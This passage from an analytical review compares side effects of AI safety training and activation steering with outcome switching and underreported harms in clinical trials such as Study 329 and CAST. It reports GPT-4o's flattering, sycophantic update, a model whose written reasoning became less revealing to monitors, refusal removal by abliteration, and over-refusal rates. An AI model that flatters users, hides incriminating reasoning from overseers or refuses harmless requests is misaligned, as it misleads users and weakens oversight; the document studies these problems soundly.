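| Qwen3-8B | 71.0 → 70.1 | 79.1 → 80.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 62.9 → 59.9 | 70.1 → 70.3 | 1.6 → 1.1 |

MMLU scores fell on every model, by 0.9 to 3.0 points, and each drop was several times the variation between training runs. Kumar and colleagues report this plainly and describe the loss as one to three points on a single benchmark. Llama's HellaSwag score also fell, by 3.2 points, although that score varied more between runs.

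The table compares one kind of safety training with another but, unlike the table of harmful responses, has no row for the models before safety training. Readers therefore can't tell how much the whole procedure lowered scores. If ordinary DPO had already lowered MMLU by five points, the total loss would be five points larger than the table shows.

The XSTest scores barely distinguish the methods. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so by the rule of three, a model that refuses none of them could still have a refusal rate of up to about 1.2% on similar prompts, and harder prompts could produce more refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas found more than twice as many refusals on OR-Bench as on XSTest for the same Llama model, so a second over-refusal test would have been worth adding.

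In Kumar and colleagues' breakdown by type of harm, their labelling model classed 4.4% of the prompts used to measure safety as "other" or not clearly harmful. On those prompts, the new method reduced the share of responses judged harmful from 51.8% to 32.1%. This counts as a safety gain, but if some of the prompts were harmless, part of it may be over-refusal.

### The same training in other languages

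Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether users of different languages lose equally from safety training. Comparing one model's scores in English and Thai wouldn't answer this, because the model might simply know less Thai. They therefore compared each model with a copy of itself without the safety behaviour. To make the copy, they edited the weights to remove a single direction in the activations that is associated with refusing, a procedure called abliteration. They define the safety cost in language L as

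Cost_L = P(the unaligned copy's answer is more helpful than the aligned model's, in language L),

and estimate it as the share of comparisons in which GPT-5-mini prefers the unaligned copy. The prompts came from XSTest, OR-Bench and its hard subset, with 100 from each in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

The abstract says that non-English users "consistently" bear a higher cost. This was broadly true of Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, which became safer by similar amounts in every language but lost more helpfulness outside English. Llama-3.3-70B showed smaller differences. In Qwen3-32B the pattern reversed:

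| Language | Safety cost, Qwen3-32B | Safety cost, Qwen3-8B trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 57.4 | 57.9 |
| Chinese | 55.6 | 41.5 |
| Vietnamese | 47.0 | 43.8 |
| Arabic | 44.1 | 41.4 |
| Thai | 45.0 | 39.5 |

Yoon and colleagues attribute the small side effects to safety training that doesn't take effect outside English. People using other languages still get helpful answers, but they also get more harmful ones. Small side effects can therefore mean weak protection, just as a method that barely unlearns anything does little damage.

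The right-hand column comes from a check on abliteration, which might damage a model in ways unrelated to safety. Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-8B from the base model, using English safety data for only one. The check supports the method, since the loss was largest in English under both procedures. But Qwen3-8B is an exception to the main result, that non-English users lost more, and nobody has run the same check on the Qwen2.5 or Gemma models, where that result appeared.

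These percentages also don't show by themselves which model was better. Two equally good models would produce a figure of 50% if the judge never called a tie, and a lower one, such as 45%, if it sometimes did.

The study's best contribution is showing what the losses consist of. On OR-Bench's hard subset, the loss in helpfulness closely followed the difference in refusals. On the other two sets, the two models refused almost equally often in most settings, but the judge, GPT-5-mini, still found differences in helpfulness that a count of refusals would miss. When both models had answered, it most often preferred one because it gave more usable or more complete information. The judgments seem reasonable, at least in three languages. Leaving out ties, one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese agreed with the judge on the better answer 88 to 93% of the time, over about 100 comparisons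 per language.

### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

The best-known side effect of behavioural training came from a product update, not a safety intervention. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, meant to improve its personality and helpfulness. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

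The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback."

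OpenAI had tested the update before release. Results on its evaluation datasets, which cover maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. So did the results of an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check. The company also had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and some of its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

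This blind spot was predictable because A/B tests at OpenAI rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. A model that learned to earn approval by flattery would therefore do well on the test because of that flattery. Unlearning researchers make a similar mistake when they test a model on the questions that its retain loss protected.

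OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try certain updates early, and publish known limitations even for small updates. It conceded that its evaluations would never catch everything.

### Regressions in system cards

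Some recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's safety testing, name the behaviours that got worse. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, on cybersecurity test cases in the company's coding tool, the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. Its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports very low over-refusal and some regressions in how the models respond to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt, which gives the models standing instructions on claude.ai. This fix doesn't automatically reach people who use the models through other companies' products, which have their own instructions.

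OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra lists a more unusual side effect. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most safety tests, but its written reasoning became less useful for catching misbehaviour. It has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. Refusal tests and knowledge exams would not have detected this change.

The same card reports that Astra did worse than Sol on hateful content in tests with images, but that the difference is not statistically significant. As with small MMLU subjects, the lack of significance does not show how large a regression the data would allow.

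These cards provide limited evidence about side effects for two reasons. First, they compare a new model with an older one that differs in far more than its safety training, so a regression might come from any part of the development process. Second, OpenAI built its main tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model will tend to look better on these cases even if it is no better overall, because the tests include the old models' failures but leave out cases where only the new model fails. OpenAI warns that the scores don't represent ordinary use. It also says that lower scores for earlier models are expected on its fixed jailbreak tests, which attackers designed to defeat those models.

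### What steering disturbs

Researchers usually find a steering direction, v, by taking a model's average activations on prompts that express a behaviour and subtracting its average activations on prompts that don't. As the model runs, they can add v to the activations or remove the part of the activations that lies along v, which is called ablation. If an activation had only two numbers, (3, 4), and v were (1, 0), adding v at strength 2 would give (5, 4) and ablating it would give (0, 4).

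In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of finding and applying such directions on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and tested each steered model on 18 datasets. The datasets cover the three targets as well as social behaviours (such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations), reasoning, honesty, moral judgment and political views.

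They summarise the results in two numbers. If y is a score between 0 and 1 before steering and y′ is the score after it,

Effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the target datasets,

Entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all the other datasets).

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as 0.5 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 counts as 0.1. Entanglement measures how much everything else changed. It squares the changes, so gains count the same as losses and a high score doesn't necessarily mean damage. It also doesn't show how the changes were distributed. Entanglement is 0.10 if one of 16 datasets drops by 40 points and the others don't change, or if all 16 change by 10 points.

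Average entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2%, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. Social behaviours and moral and political judgment changed most, by over 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% on the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour degraded by 76%. Testing a steered model only on reasoning benchmarks would therefore have revealed almost none of the damage. Steering to reduce hallucination also shifted political views by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

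Methods with the same target can also have different side effects. Siu and colleagues tried to stop Llama-3.1-8B from inventing facts. Two methods, PCA and CAA, partly succeeded, each improving accuracy by roughly half over the original model. But PCA also made the model better at sticking to a document it had been given, while CAA made it worse. A side-effect evaluation set that didn't test this skill would not have shown the difference.

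Much of the clearest evidence concerns removing refusals, which attacks a model's safety rather than improving it. Siu and colleagues did not test increasing refusals because earlier work had found that this makes models refuse everything. The interventions meant to make models safer were weaker. Bias steering never achieved 20% of the possible improvement, and on Gemma-2-2B four of the five methods made hallucination worse on average.

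The amount of disturbance also depends on how researchers choose the steering layer and strength. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt resembled the intended kind worked well for refusal but badly for bias, because prompts about bias looked so much like ordinary ones that the steering switched on when it shouldn't have.

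### Forecasting side effects before steering

Testing every behaviour after every change takes a lot of resources, so Ong and colleagues tried to predict the side effects of steering, much as *PreUnlearn* did for unlearning. They first measured these effects by listing 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, initiative and refusal, and steering three models towards each one they could reliably control, at five strengths. Another language model scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. Each entry in the resulting table of side effects is the slope of behaviour j's score against the strength of steering towards behaviour i.

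Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so general disturbance of the model doesn't explain the effects. A single pattern, from terse to elaborate answers, accounted for about 64% of the variance. Steering towards benign compliance or a particular writing style can also weaken refusals, according to earlier studies that Ong and colleagues cite.

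The similarity between two steering directions is a poor predictor of side effects, because side effects are often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between two directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict opposite effects. Even the best similarity measure explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. A direction's similarity to the refusal direction also failed to predict its effect on refusals, so researchers can't use it to show that a vector is safe.

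Ong and colleagues' own method needs only ordinary, unsteered text:

1. Train a probe r_j for each behaviour, which estimates from the activations at a later layer how strongly the text shows that behaviour.
2. Fit a linear map W that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the layer where steering will happen.
3. Predict the effect of steering direction v_i on behaviour j as the inner product of W·v_i and r_j.

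The method ranked the side effects of unfamiliar behaviours with a correlation of 0.27 to 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Repeating the measurements on different prompts gave a correlation of 0.79 to 0.91, so the method missed much of the predictable variation. It was better at predicting direction: among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it correctly predicted whether steering would strengthen or weaken the behaviour 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less accurate at finding the largest effects than a list of behaviours that usually change a lot.

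This could help a researcher decide what to test first, but it can't replace the tests. The correlations cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise well. The scores also depend on the judge. A second language model largely agreed with the first, but human raters who didn't know how each response had been produced reproduced its ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours.

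### Costs that developers accept

A developer might reply that many of these tradeoffs are deliberate. Someone who deploys s1.1-32B could reasonably accept a seven-point drop in reasoning accuracy to halve its harmful answers, and a company worried about cyberattacks might prefer Sonnet 5 even though it refuses more legitimate security work.

This is a fair defence when the loss comes with some gain in safety, but it doesn't always. Huang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model called LIMO-32B on SafeChain. Its GPQA score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. After the same training, a DeepSeek model answered two fewer of the 198 GPQA questions correctly, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because SafeChain's text came from a related DeepSeek model.

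These results vary too much to assume that the tax is inevitable, yet *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* defines it as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid the tax, better defines it as a negative difference in reasoning performance, J(θ) − J(θ₀), where θ is the model after safety training and θ₀ is the model before it. Under this definition, the size of the tax can be measured, but only for reasoning.

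The people who decide that a trade-off is acceptable may not be the users it affects. In the Qwen2.5 and Gemma models, users who wrote in languages other than English lost more helpfulness than English speakers for about the same gain in safety.

Some interventions also do well under broad testing. Siu and colleagues checked for damage across all 18 datasets and found that PCA steering on Llama-3.1-8B reduced both kinds of hallucination and improved some social behaviours. Their entanglement measure counts these improvements as disturbance. On Gemma-2-2B, however, the same method made hallucination worse.

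## What did clinical trials reveal about switched endpoints and unreported harms?

Readers of a paper on unlearning or steering usually can't tell whether its authors ran other tests and left them out. Readers of clinical trials had the same problem until researchers gained access to the plans that investigators write before a trial starts. The researchers compared these plans with the published articles and found that investigators often change their outcomes without saying so and report harms less completely than benefits.

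### Checking an article against its plan

The comparison uses up to three documents. The protocol is the full plan, which investigators submit to an ethics committee. The registry entry is a shorter public summary on a site such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which keeps dated copies of earlier versions. The last is the published article. A checker lists every outcome in the plan, notes which are primary, and looks for each in the article, then searches the article for outcomes the plan doesn't mention.

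Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials*, compared trial protocols with published articles, using the files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in Denmark. The committees had received 274 protocols for randomised trials in 1994 and 1995, and 102 of those trials had led to a published article. Those 102 trials had 3,736 outcomes in total, with a median of 27 per trial.

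In 82 of the trials, the protocol or the article named a primary outcome. The two documents disagreed about it in 51 of these, or 62%. (*Catalogue of bias* gives the figure as 63 of 102 trials, which is a slip.) Some trials had more than one kind of discrepancy:

| Discrepancy | Trials |
| --- | --- |
| The article demoted a planned primary outcome | 26 |
| The article omitted a planned primary outcome | 20 |
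| The article promoted a lesser outcome to primary | 12 |
| The article had a primary outcome that the protocol never mentioned | 11 |

None of the articles mentioned a change to the protocol.

The 62% includes changes in both directions, so it doesn't measure how many investigators went looking for a better result. The changes favoured statistically significant primary outcomes in 16 trials, non-significant ones in 14, and both in 11. Chan and colleagues couldn't tell in the other 10. They suggest that a switch might favour a non-significant result because the significant one favoured the control treatment, for example, or because the outcome was a harm, where investigators often hope to find no difference. Some protocols were also too vague to show which outcome was primary.

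The evidence of bias is stronger for how completely the articles reported each outcome. Chan and colleagues called an outcome fully reported if the article gave enough data for a later reviewer to include it in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials. An article that gave only a p-value, or only the words "no significant difference", did not qualify. For each trial they then calculated

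Odds ratio = (a/b) / (c/d),

where a and b are the numbers of significant outcomes that were fully and incompletely reported, and c and d are the same numbers for non-significant outcomes. A ratio of 1 would mean that significance made no difference.

The pooled odds ratio was 2.4 for benefits (95% interval 1.4 to 4.0) and 4.7 for harms (1.8 to 12.0). If investigators fully report half of their non-significant outcomes, they fully report 71% of the significant ones at a ratio of 2.4 and 82% at a ratio of 4.7. The estimate for harms is rough because only 18 trials had the mixture of outcomes needed to calculate it.

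Chan and colleagues also asked the investigators whether they had left any outcomes out. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, but the documents showed that all 42 had. Some investigators later gave reasons for leaving out measures of benefit, citing lack of space, lack of clinical importance and lack of statistical significance equally often. Omitting a result because it wasn't significant is outcome reporting bias by definition, though the investigator may not have intended to mislead anyone.

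### How common is it?

Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, found five studies that had followed trials from protocol to publication to look for outcome reporting bias. Between 40% and 62% of the trials in these studies had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. Three studies found that statistically significant outcomes had higher odds of being fully reported than non-significant ones, with odds ratios from 2.2 to 4.7. The review did not pool the results because the studies differed too much.

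These are the figures people usually quote, but all five studies covered trials approved between 1988 and 1998, before the main medical journals made registration a condition of publication. The top of each range also comes from the Danish trials. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, which used articles and a survey of their authors, found smaller odds ratios of 2.0 for benefits and 1.9 for harms. But it did not use protocols, so it would have missed any outcome that neither the article nor its authors mentioned.

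Later estimates vary widely, depending largely on what the checkers count as inconsistent and which documents they compare. In *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports*, Li, Abbade and colleagues (2018) covered 37 studies and found rates of inconsistent outcome reporting from 14% to 100%.

The lowest rate of changed primary endpoints I know of comes from Liang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of primary endpoints between publications, registries, and protocols*. They checked large cancer trials published from 2013 to 2015 in five leading journals that had policies of making protocols public. Only 8 of 215 trials (3.7%) had a different primary endpoint in the article. Liang and colleagues see this as a clear improvement, and it probably is one, but part of the contrast with the Danish trials comes from their method. They did not count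 changes that the authors had disclosed and reasonably explained. When a protocol had several versions, they used the latest, so an endpoint changed midway through the trial could count as a match. They also had to leave out more than a third of the trials because no protocol was available, despite the journals' policies.

Registry entries can also mislead a checker. Liang and colleagues found that about 8% of the entries did not match the protocol on the primary endpoint. An article that follows its protocol may therefore look as if it switched outcomes because someone filled in the registry form carelessly.

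Investigators can also keep the planned outcome but change how they analyse it. They may plan to compare everyone in the groups to which they were assigned, then report only on patients who took the treatment as instructed. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* (Dwan, Altman and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 22 studies of such discrepancies, covering 3,140 trials. None of the 22 had examined whether investigators chose the analysis because of its result, so nobody could say how much bias such choices caused.

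### COMPare writes to the journals

By 2015, trial registries were well established and hundreds of journals endorsed the CONSORT guideline, which requires authors to report every planned outcome and explain any change. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether five of the best-known journals kept to it. They checked all 67 trials those journals published over six weeks against the outcomes specified before each trial began, using the protocol if they could find it and the registry entry otherwise. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours.

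If an article openly declared a change, COMPare counted the outcome as correctly reported. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The team wrote a letter to the journal about each one:

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correct | Secondary outcomes correct | Letters published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 2 of 2 |
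| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 0 of 20 |

The *BMJ*'s 25% is one outcome out of four, which is too few to judge the journal by. The *New England Journal* row is more informative, since its trials nearly always reported the primary outcome properly but reported fewer than half of the secondary ones. A check of primary endpoints alone, like Liang and colleagues', would have found little wrong with these trials.

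The articles also contained 365 outcomes that the investigators had not planned and did not declare as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. This count depends on a strict reading of CONSORT, under which each time of measurement is a separate outcome. One trial measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years without specifying any of them in advance, so COMPare counted 21 new outcomes. The trial's investigators objected that this exaggerated the problem. Their objection to the total was fair, but an investigator who can choose among six follow-up dates has six chances of a good result.

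Editors at *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they didn't have space for every planned outcome, but their articles reported several unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also suggested that readers could compare the documents for themselves. In comments to journalists, it disputed COMPare's assessment of one hepatitis C trial. COMPare had said that the article omitted a measurement planned for four weeks after treatment ended. The editors pointed to a week-four figure in the article, but that figure was from the fourth week of treatment.

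In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed replies from 20 trial teams to the 23 published letters. Eight teams acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and only one of the 58 articles received a correction. Three teams apologised for not having updated the registry entry to match the article, which would have hidden the change.

COMPare showed that undisclosed changes were still routine in journals that had promised to prevent them, and that complaints seldom led to a correction. It did not assess how many of these changes made a treatment look better. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found eight studies that had looked at this question, and switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials.

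### Changes that investigators can defend

Editors at *Annals* objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Chan and colleagues likewise accept that investigators may drop a primary outcome if a practical obstacle prevents them from measuring it or if new evidence shows that the measure is unreliable. Under CONSORT, authors may also make such changes but should report what they changed and why. COMPare followed its own advice by disclosing that it had added two outcomes to its protocol at the end of the study.

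The PATHWAY-2 researchers, who tested drugs for high blood pressure, told COMPare that they had registered all their reported endpoints before anyone learned which patients had received which drug. If so, the results can't have guided their choice, just as they didn't in the trial that added an endpoint because too few patients were dying. But readers can tell a harmless change from a self-serving one only if the article discloses the change and its timing, which takes a sentence or two.

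Several teams also argued that the discrepancies didn't affect their main conclusions. That may well be true in most cases, but readers can't check without seeing the missing outcomes.

### A better heartbeat and more deaths

Investigators can report every outcome faithfully and still mislead doctors if they measured the wrong thing. Many trials use a surrogate endpoint in place of the outcome patients care about because the surrogate is quicker or cheaper to measure. For example, trials often measure blood pressure instead of strokes.

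The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known warning about surrogate endpoints. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, without evidence that this prevented deaths. CAST tested whether it did.

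The investigators first gave each patient a drug and recorded the heart's rhythm. Only patients whose extra beats the drug suppressed entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Treatment had therefore already worked in everyone who was randomized, as judged by the surrogate.

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final figures for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is one extra death for about every 21 people treated. The investigators had stopped this part of the trial early. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing mild or symptomless arrhythmias after a heart attack does not improve survival and can increase mortality.

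The extra beats predicted death in untreated patients, but they might only have been a sign of a badly damaged heart, and a drug can suppress them and still kill the patient in some other way. A surrogate is useful only if a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the real outcome, and nobody had checked whether this was true of the extra beats. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended the trial's result from patients who had recently had heart attacks to people with quite different heart conditions.

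MMLU is a surrogate in the same sense. Better models tend to score higher on it, but after NPO, Qwen2.5-14B still scored reasonably well even though it couldn't solve any school maths problems in writing.

### Why articles report harms worse than benefits

In the Danish trials, articles incompletely reported a median of 50% of the outcomes that measured benefit and 65% of those that measured harm. Part of the reason is that trials are designed to test benefits. Investigators choose one or two primary outcomes, recruit enough patients to measure them, and examine everyone on fixed dates. A treatment can cause dozens of different harms, many of them unexpected, so the protocol often doesn't list them.

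Serious harms are also usually rare. The median Danish trial that compared separate groups had 151 patients. If a drug doubled the risk of some harm from 2% to 4%, a trial of that size would have, on average, about three cases on the drug and one or two on placebo, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 1,100 patients in each group.

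The odds ratio of 4.7 for harms means that investigators were more likely to give full figures for significant harms than for non-significant ones, so it isn't evidence that they hid harms they had clearly demonstrated. But a rare harm will hardly ever be significant in a single trial, so articles tend to leave out the figures a reviewer would need to detect it, as in the CEBM's hypothetical example of a blood-pressure drug.

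Investigators collect much of their data on harms by asking patients how they have been feeling and writing down what they mention, rather than asking every patient about particular symptoms at every visit. Open questions can catch unexpected harms, but they miss symptoms that patients forget, find embarrassing or don't connect with the treatment. *Physical harms in colorectal cancer screening* (Bie, Martiny and colleagues, 2025) cites a French study in which specialists had reported only 52% of the moderate and severe complications of screening that patients and their family doctors described.

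An open question produces a long list of events, and authors have to decide which to print. Mayo-Wilson, Fusco and colleagues (2019) studied these decisions in *Opportunities for selective reporting of harms in randomized clinical trials*, using trials of gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain, and quetiapine, a drug for bipolar depression. They found that reports used many different rules, such as listing only events above a certain frequency, and that different rules applied to the same trial would give readers different lists of harms. An invented trial with 200 patients in each group shows how:

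| Event | Drug | Placebo | At least 5% in either group | At least 5% on the drug and twice the placebo rate | Statistically significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headache | 30 | 28 | Listed | Left out | Left out |
| Nausea | 26 | 10 | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Fainting | 8 | 1 | Left out | Left out | Listed |
| Suicidal thoughts | 6 | 1 | Left out | Left out | Left out |

All three rules sound reasonable, but all of them would leave out the suicidal thoughts. A frequency threshold tends to keep common, minor events and drop rare, grave ones. How investigators name events also affects what gets reported. If they had recorded half of the fainting cases as "collapse", neither half would have been significant, and fainting would have disappeared from the last column too. Authors who choose the rule after seeing the data can decide which harms to show while still following the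 rule.

Bie and colleagues identified 17 types of physical harm from colorectal cancer screening, such as bleeding and perforation of the bowel, and checked how many of them 24 randomised trials had reported. The median was 4. Sixteen trials reported on bleeding, seven on deaths from the procedure and none on complications of sedation. The list is somewhat uneven, since two of its 17 entries are "other harms" and the total number of complications. But when a trial report doesn't mention deaths, readers can't tell whether there were none or the researchers didn't check.

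Fourteen of the 24 trials had a published protocol, and Bie and colleagues found that seven of these departed from it in how they reported harms. In five of the seven, the protocol had not specified how the investigators would report harms, and the article then reported some. Only two trials left out something they had planned to measure. One protocol included pain and discomfort, but the article covered only pain. The other included adverse events at 3, 6 and 12 months, but the article reported them only at 3 months. In this group of trials, vague or missing plans were a bigger problem than broken ones, since a checker can't tell whether investigators left out planned outcomes without a clear record of the plan.

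### Study 329

Study 329, an antidepressant trial, had both switched endpoints and badly reported harms. The drug company SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, sponsored it in the 1990s. The trial compared paroxetine with placebo and an older antidepressant, imipramine, over eight weeks in 275 adolescents with major depression. Keller, Ryan and colleagues published the results in 2001 in *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression*, and concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective.

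The protocol had named two primary outcomes, both based on the Hamilton scale, a standard score for symptoms of depression. They were the average change in score and the share of patients who responded, meaning that their score fell by at least half or reached 8 or less. Paroxetine did not do significantly better than placebo on either of these or on any of the protocol's six secondary outcomes.

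The article emphasised other measures. The planned definition of response covered patients whose score had either halved or fallen to 8 or less. About 67% of patients on paroxetine and 55% on placebo met it, and the difference was not significant. Counting only the patients whose score had fallen to 8 or less gave 63% and 46%, a significant difference. The article presented this as a separate outcome, along with three other favourable ones that were not in the protocol.

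Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, used internal company documents to reconstruct what had happened. They counted at least 19 outcomes beyond the eight in the protocol, and paroxetine had done significantly better on 4 of the 27. If the drug had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result among 27 would be 75%. But many of the outcomes measured mood in slightly different ways, so they were not independent, and several could easily have favored paroxetine together.

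Keller and colleagues have defended the additional measures, saying that the academic authors added them before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment, because specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale suited young people. The PATHWAY-2 authors offered the same defence. If it is correct, the choice of measures was less suspect than it looks, but that doesn't excuse the article's failure to make clear that the drug had missed every outcome in the protocol.

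The harms were harder to uncover. The company's coding system recorded suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", which most readers would take to mean moodiness. The article reported five cases under that term among patients on paroxetine. It also grouped psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness as nervous system disorders. Headaches were common in every group, so including them made the difference in psychiatric events look smaller. The article attributed only one of the 11 serious adverse events on paroxetine, a headache, to the drug.

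*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial using the company's full study report and the original case forms, which record what doctors wrote about each patient. The forms ran to tens of thousands of pages, so the team read those of 93 patients, most of whom had dropped out. Using the outcomes in the protocol, they found average improvements of 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, which was not a statistically significant difference. They also found events in the forms that had never been entered in the company's database, and they recoded all the events with a standard medical dictionary. By their count, 11 patients on paroxetine had suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, far more than on placebo.

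Coding involves judgment, and some of the team had previously advised lawyers in cases against makers of antidepressants. But the finding on efficacy hardly depends on judgment, and the finding on harm has independent support. The FDA pooled 24 trials of antidepressants in children and adolescents and found that about 4% of patients on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo. Very few of those trials could have established a difference of that size on their own. In 2004 the FDA ordered a prominent warning on the labels.

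Anyone who compared the protocol of Study 329 with the published article would have noticed the switched endpoints but not the suicidal behaviour, because the article reported those cases under a name that concealed what they were. Only someone with the original records could have corrected the label.

### What CONSORT Harms 2022 asks for

The main CONSORT checklist long had a single item on harms. An extension published in 2004 added more detail. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues updated that extension in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (2023), which replaces the 2004 version. The update modifies 13 items in the main checklist and adds three, so that authors address harms throughout the article instead of in one paragraph near the end.

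Authors should say which harms they planned to assess, how they defined them and how long they monitored patients for them. They should state whether they asked every patient about a harm or relied on patients to mention it, how they coded and grouped events, and how they decided whether the treatment had caused them. For each group, they should report the number of patients affected as well as the number of events, because ten seizures could have occurred in one patient or in ten. They should also report how many patients stopped treatment because of harm. If they looked for a harm and found no cases, they should report that too.

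With this information, a reader of the Study 329 article could at least have asked what "emotional lability" covered. But the guideline doesn't specify which harms to look for, and authors can ignore it. Bie and colleagues report that trials of colorectal screening seldom used the 2004 version. They want researchers, doctors and patients in the field to agree on a core outcome set, a short list of harms, including deaths, bleeding and perforations, that every trial would have to measure and report even when the number is zero.

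## Do AI safety papers choose their outcomes after seeing the results?

Researchers could catch the switched endpoints in the Danish trials because the ethics committees had kept the protocols. Most AI papers have no protocol, so a reader who suspects that a team dropped a bad result has little to check the paper against. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues write in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) that preregistration has not caught on in the field, and Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams note in *Reproducibility* (2025) that AI venues don't require it. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues offer a 32-item reporting checklist in *reforms* (2023) for science that uses machine learning, but it doesn't cover papers that develop machine-learning methods, which include most unlearning and steering papers.

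### The missing audit

Nobody appears to have published an audit that compares what papers on unlearning, safety training or steering measured with what they reported. An auditor could look for unreported tests in the papers' code, appendices and earlier versions, which preprint servers keep. Until somebody does this for a good sample of papers, we have no basis for guessing whether the rate in AI safety is higher or lower than the Danish figure of 62%.

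The closest audits don't test whether researchers chose their outcomes after seeing the results. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a scheme in which authors fill in a checklist that links results in their paper to the code behind them. An AI agent then runs the code where it can and compares the output with the paper. This can expose a wrong number but not a benchmark that the authors left out, because the checklist covers only results in the paper.

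*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) comes closer to answering this question. It uses AI agents to rerun the analyses in empirical research papers with many defensible alternative methods, and compares a paper's public versions where earlier ones exist. In one case, the published version omitted a test from an earlier version, and the test gave a null result when the agents repeated it. In another, only one of several ways of constructing the sample produced a statistically significant result, and it was the published one. The paper warns that such patterns don't establish selective reporting or intent. This caution is reasonable because an editor may have asked for the test to be cut.

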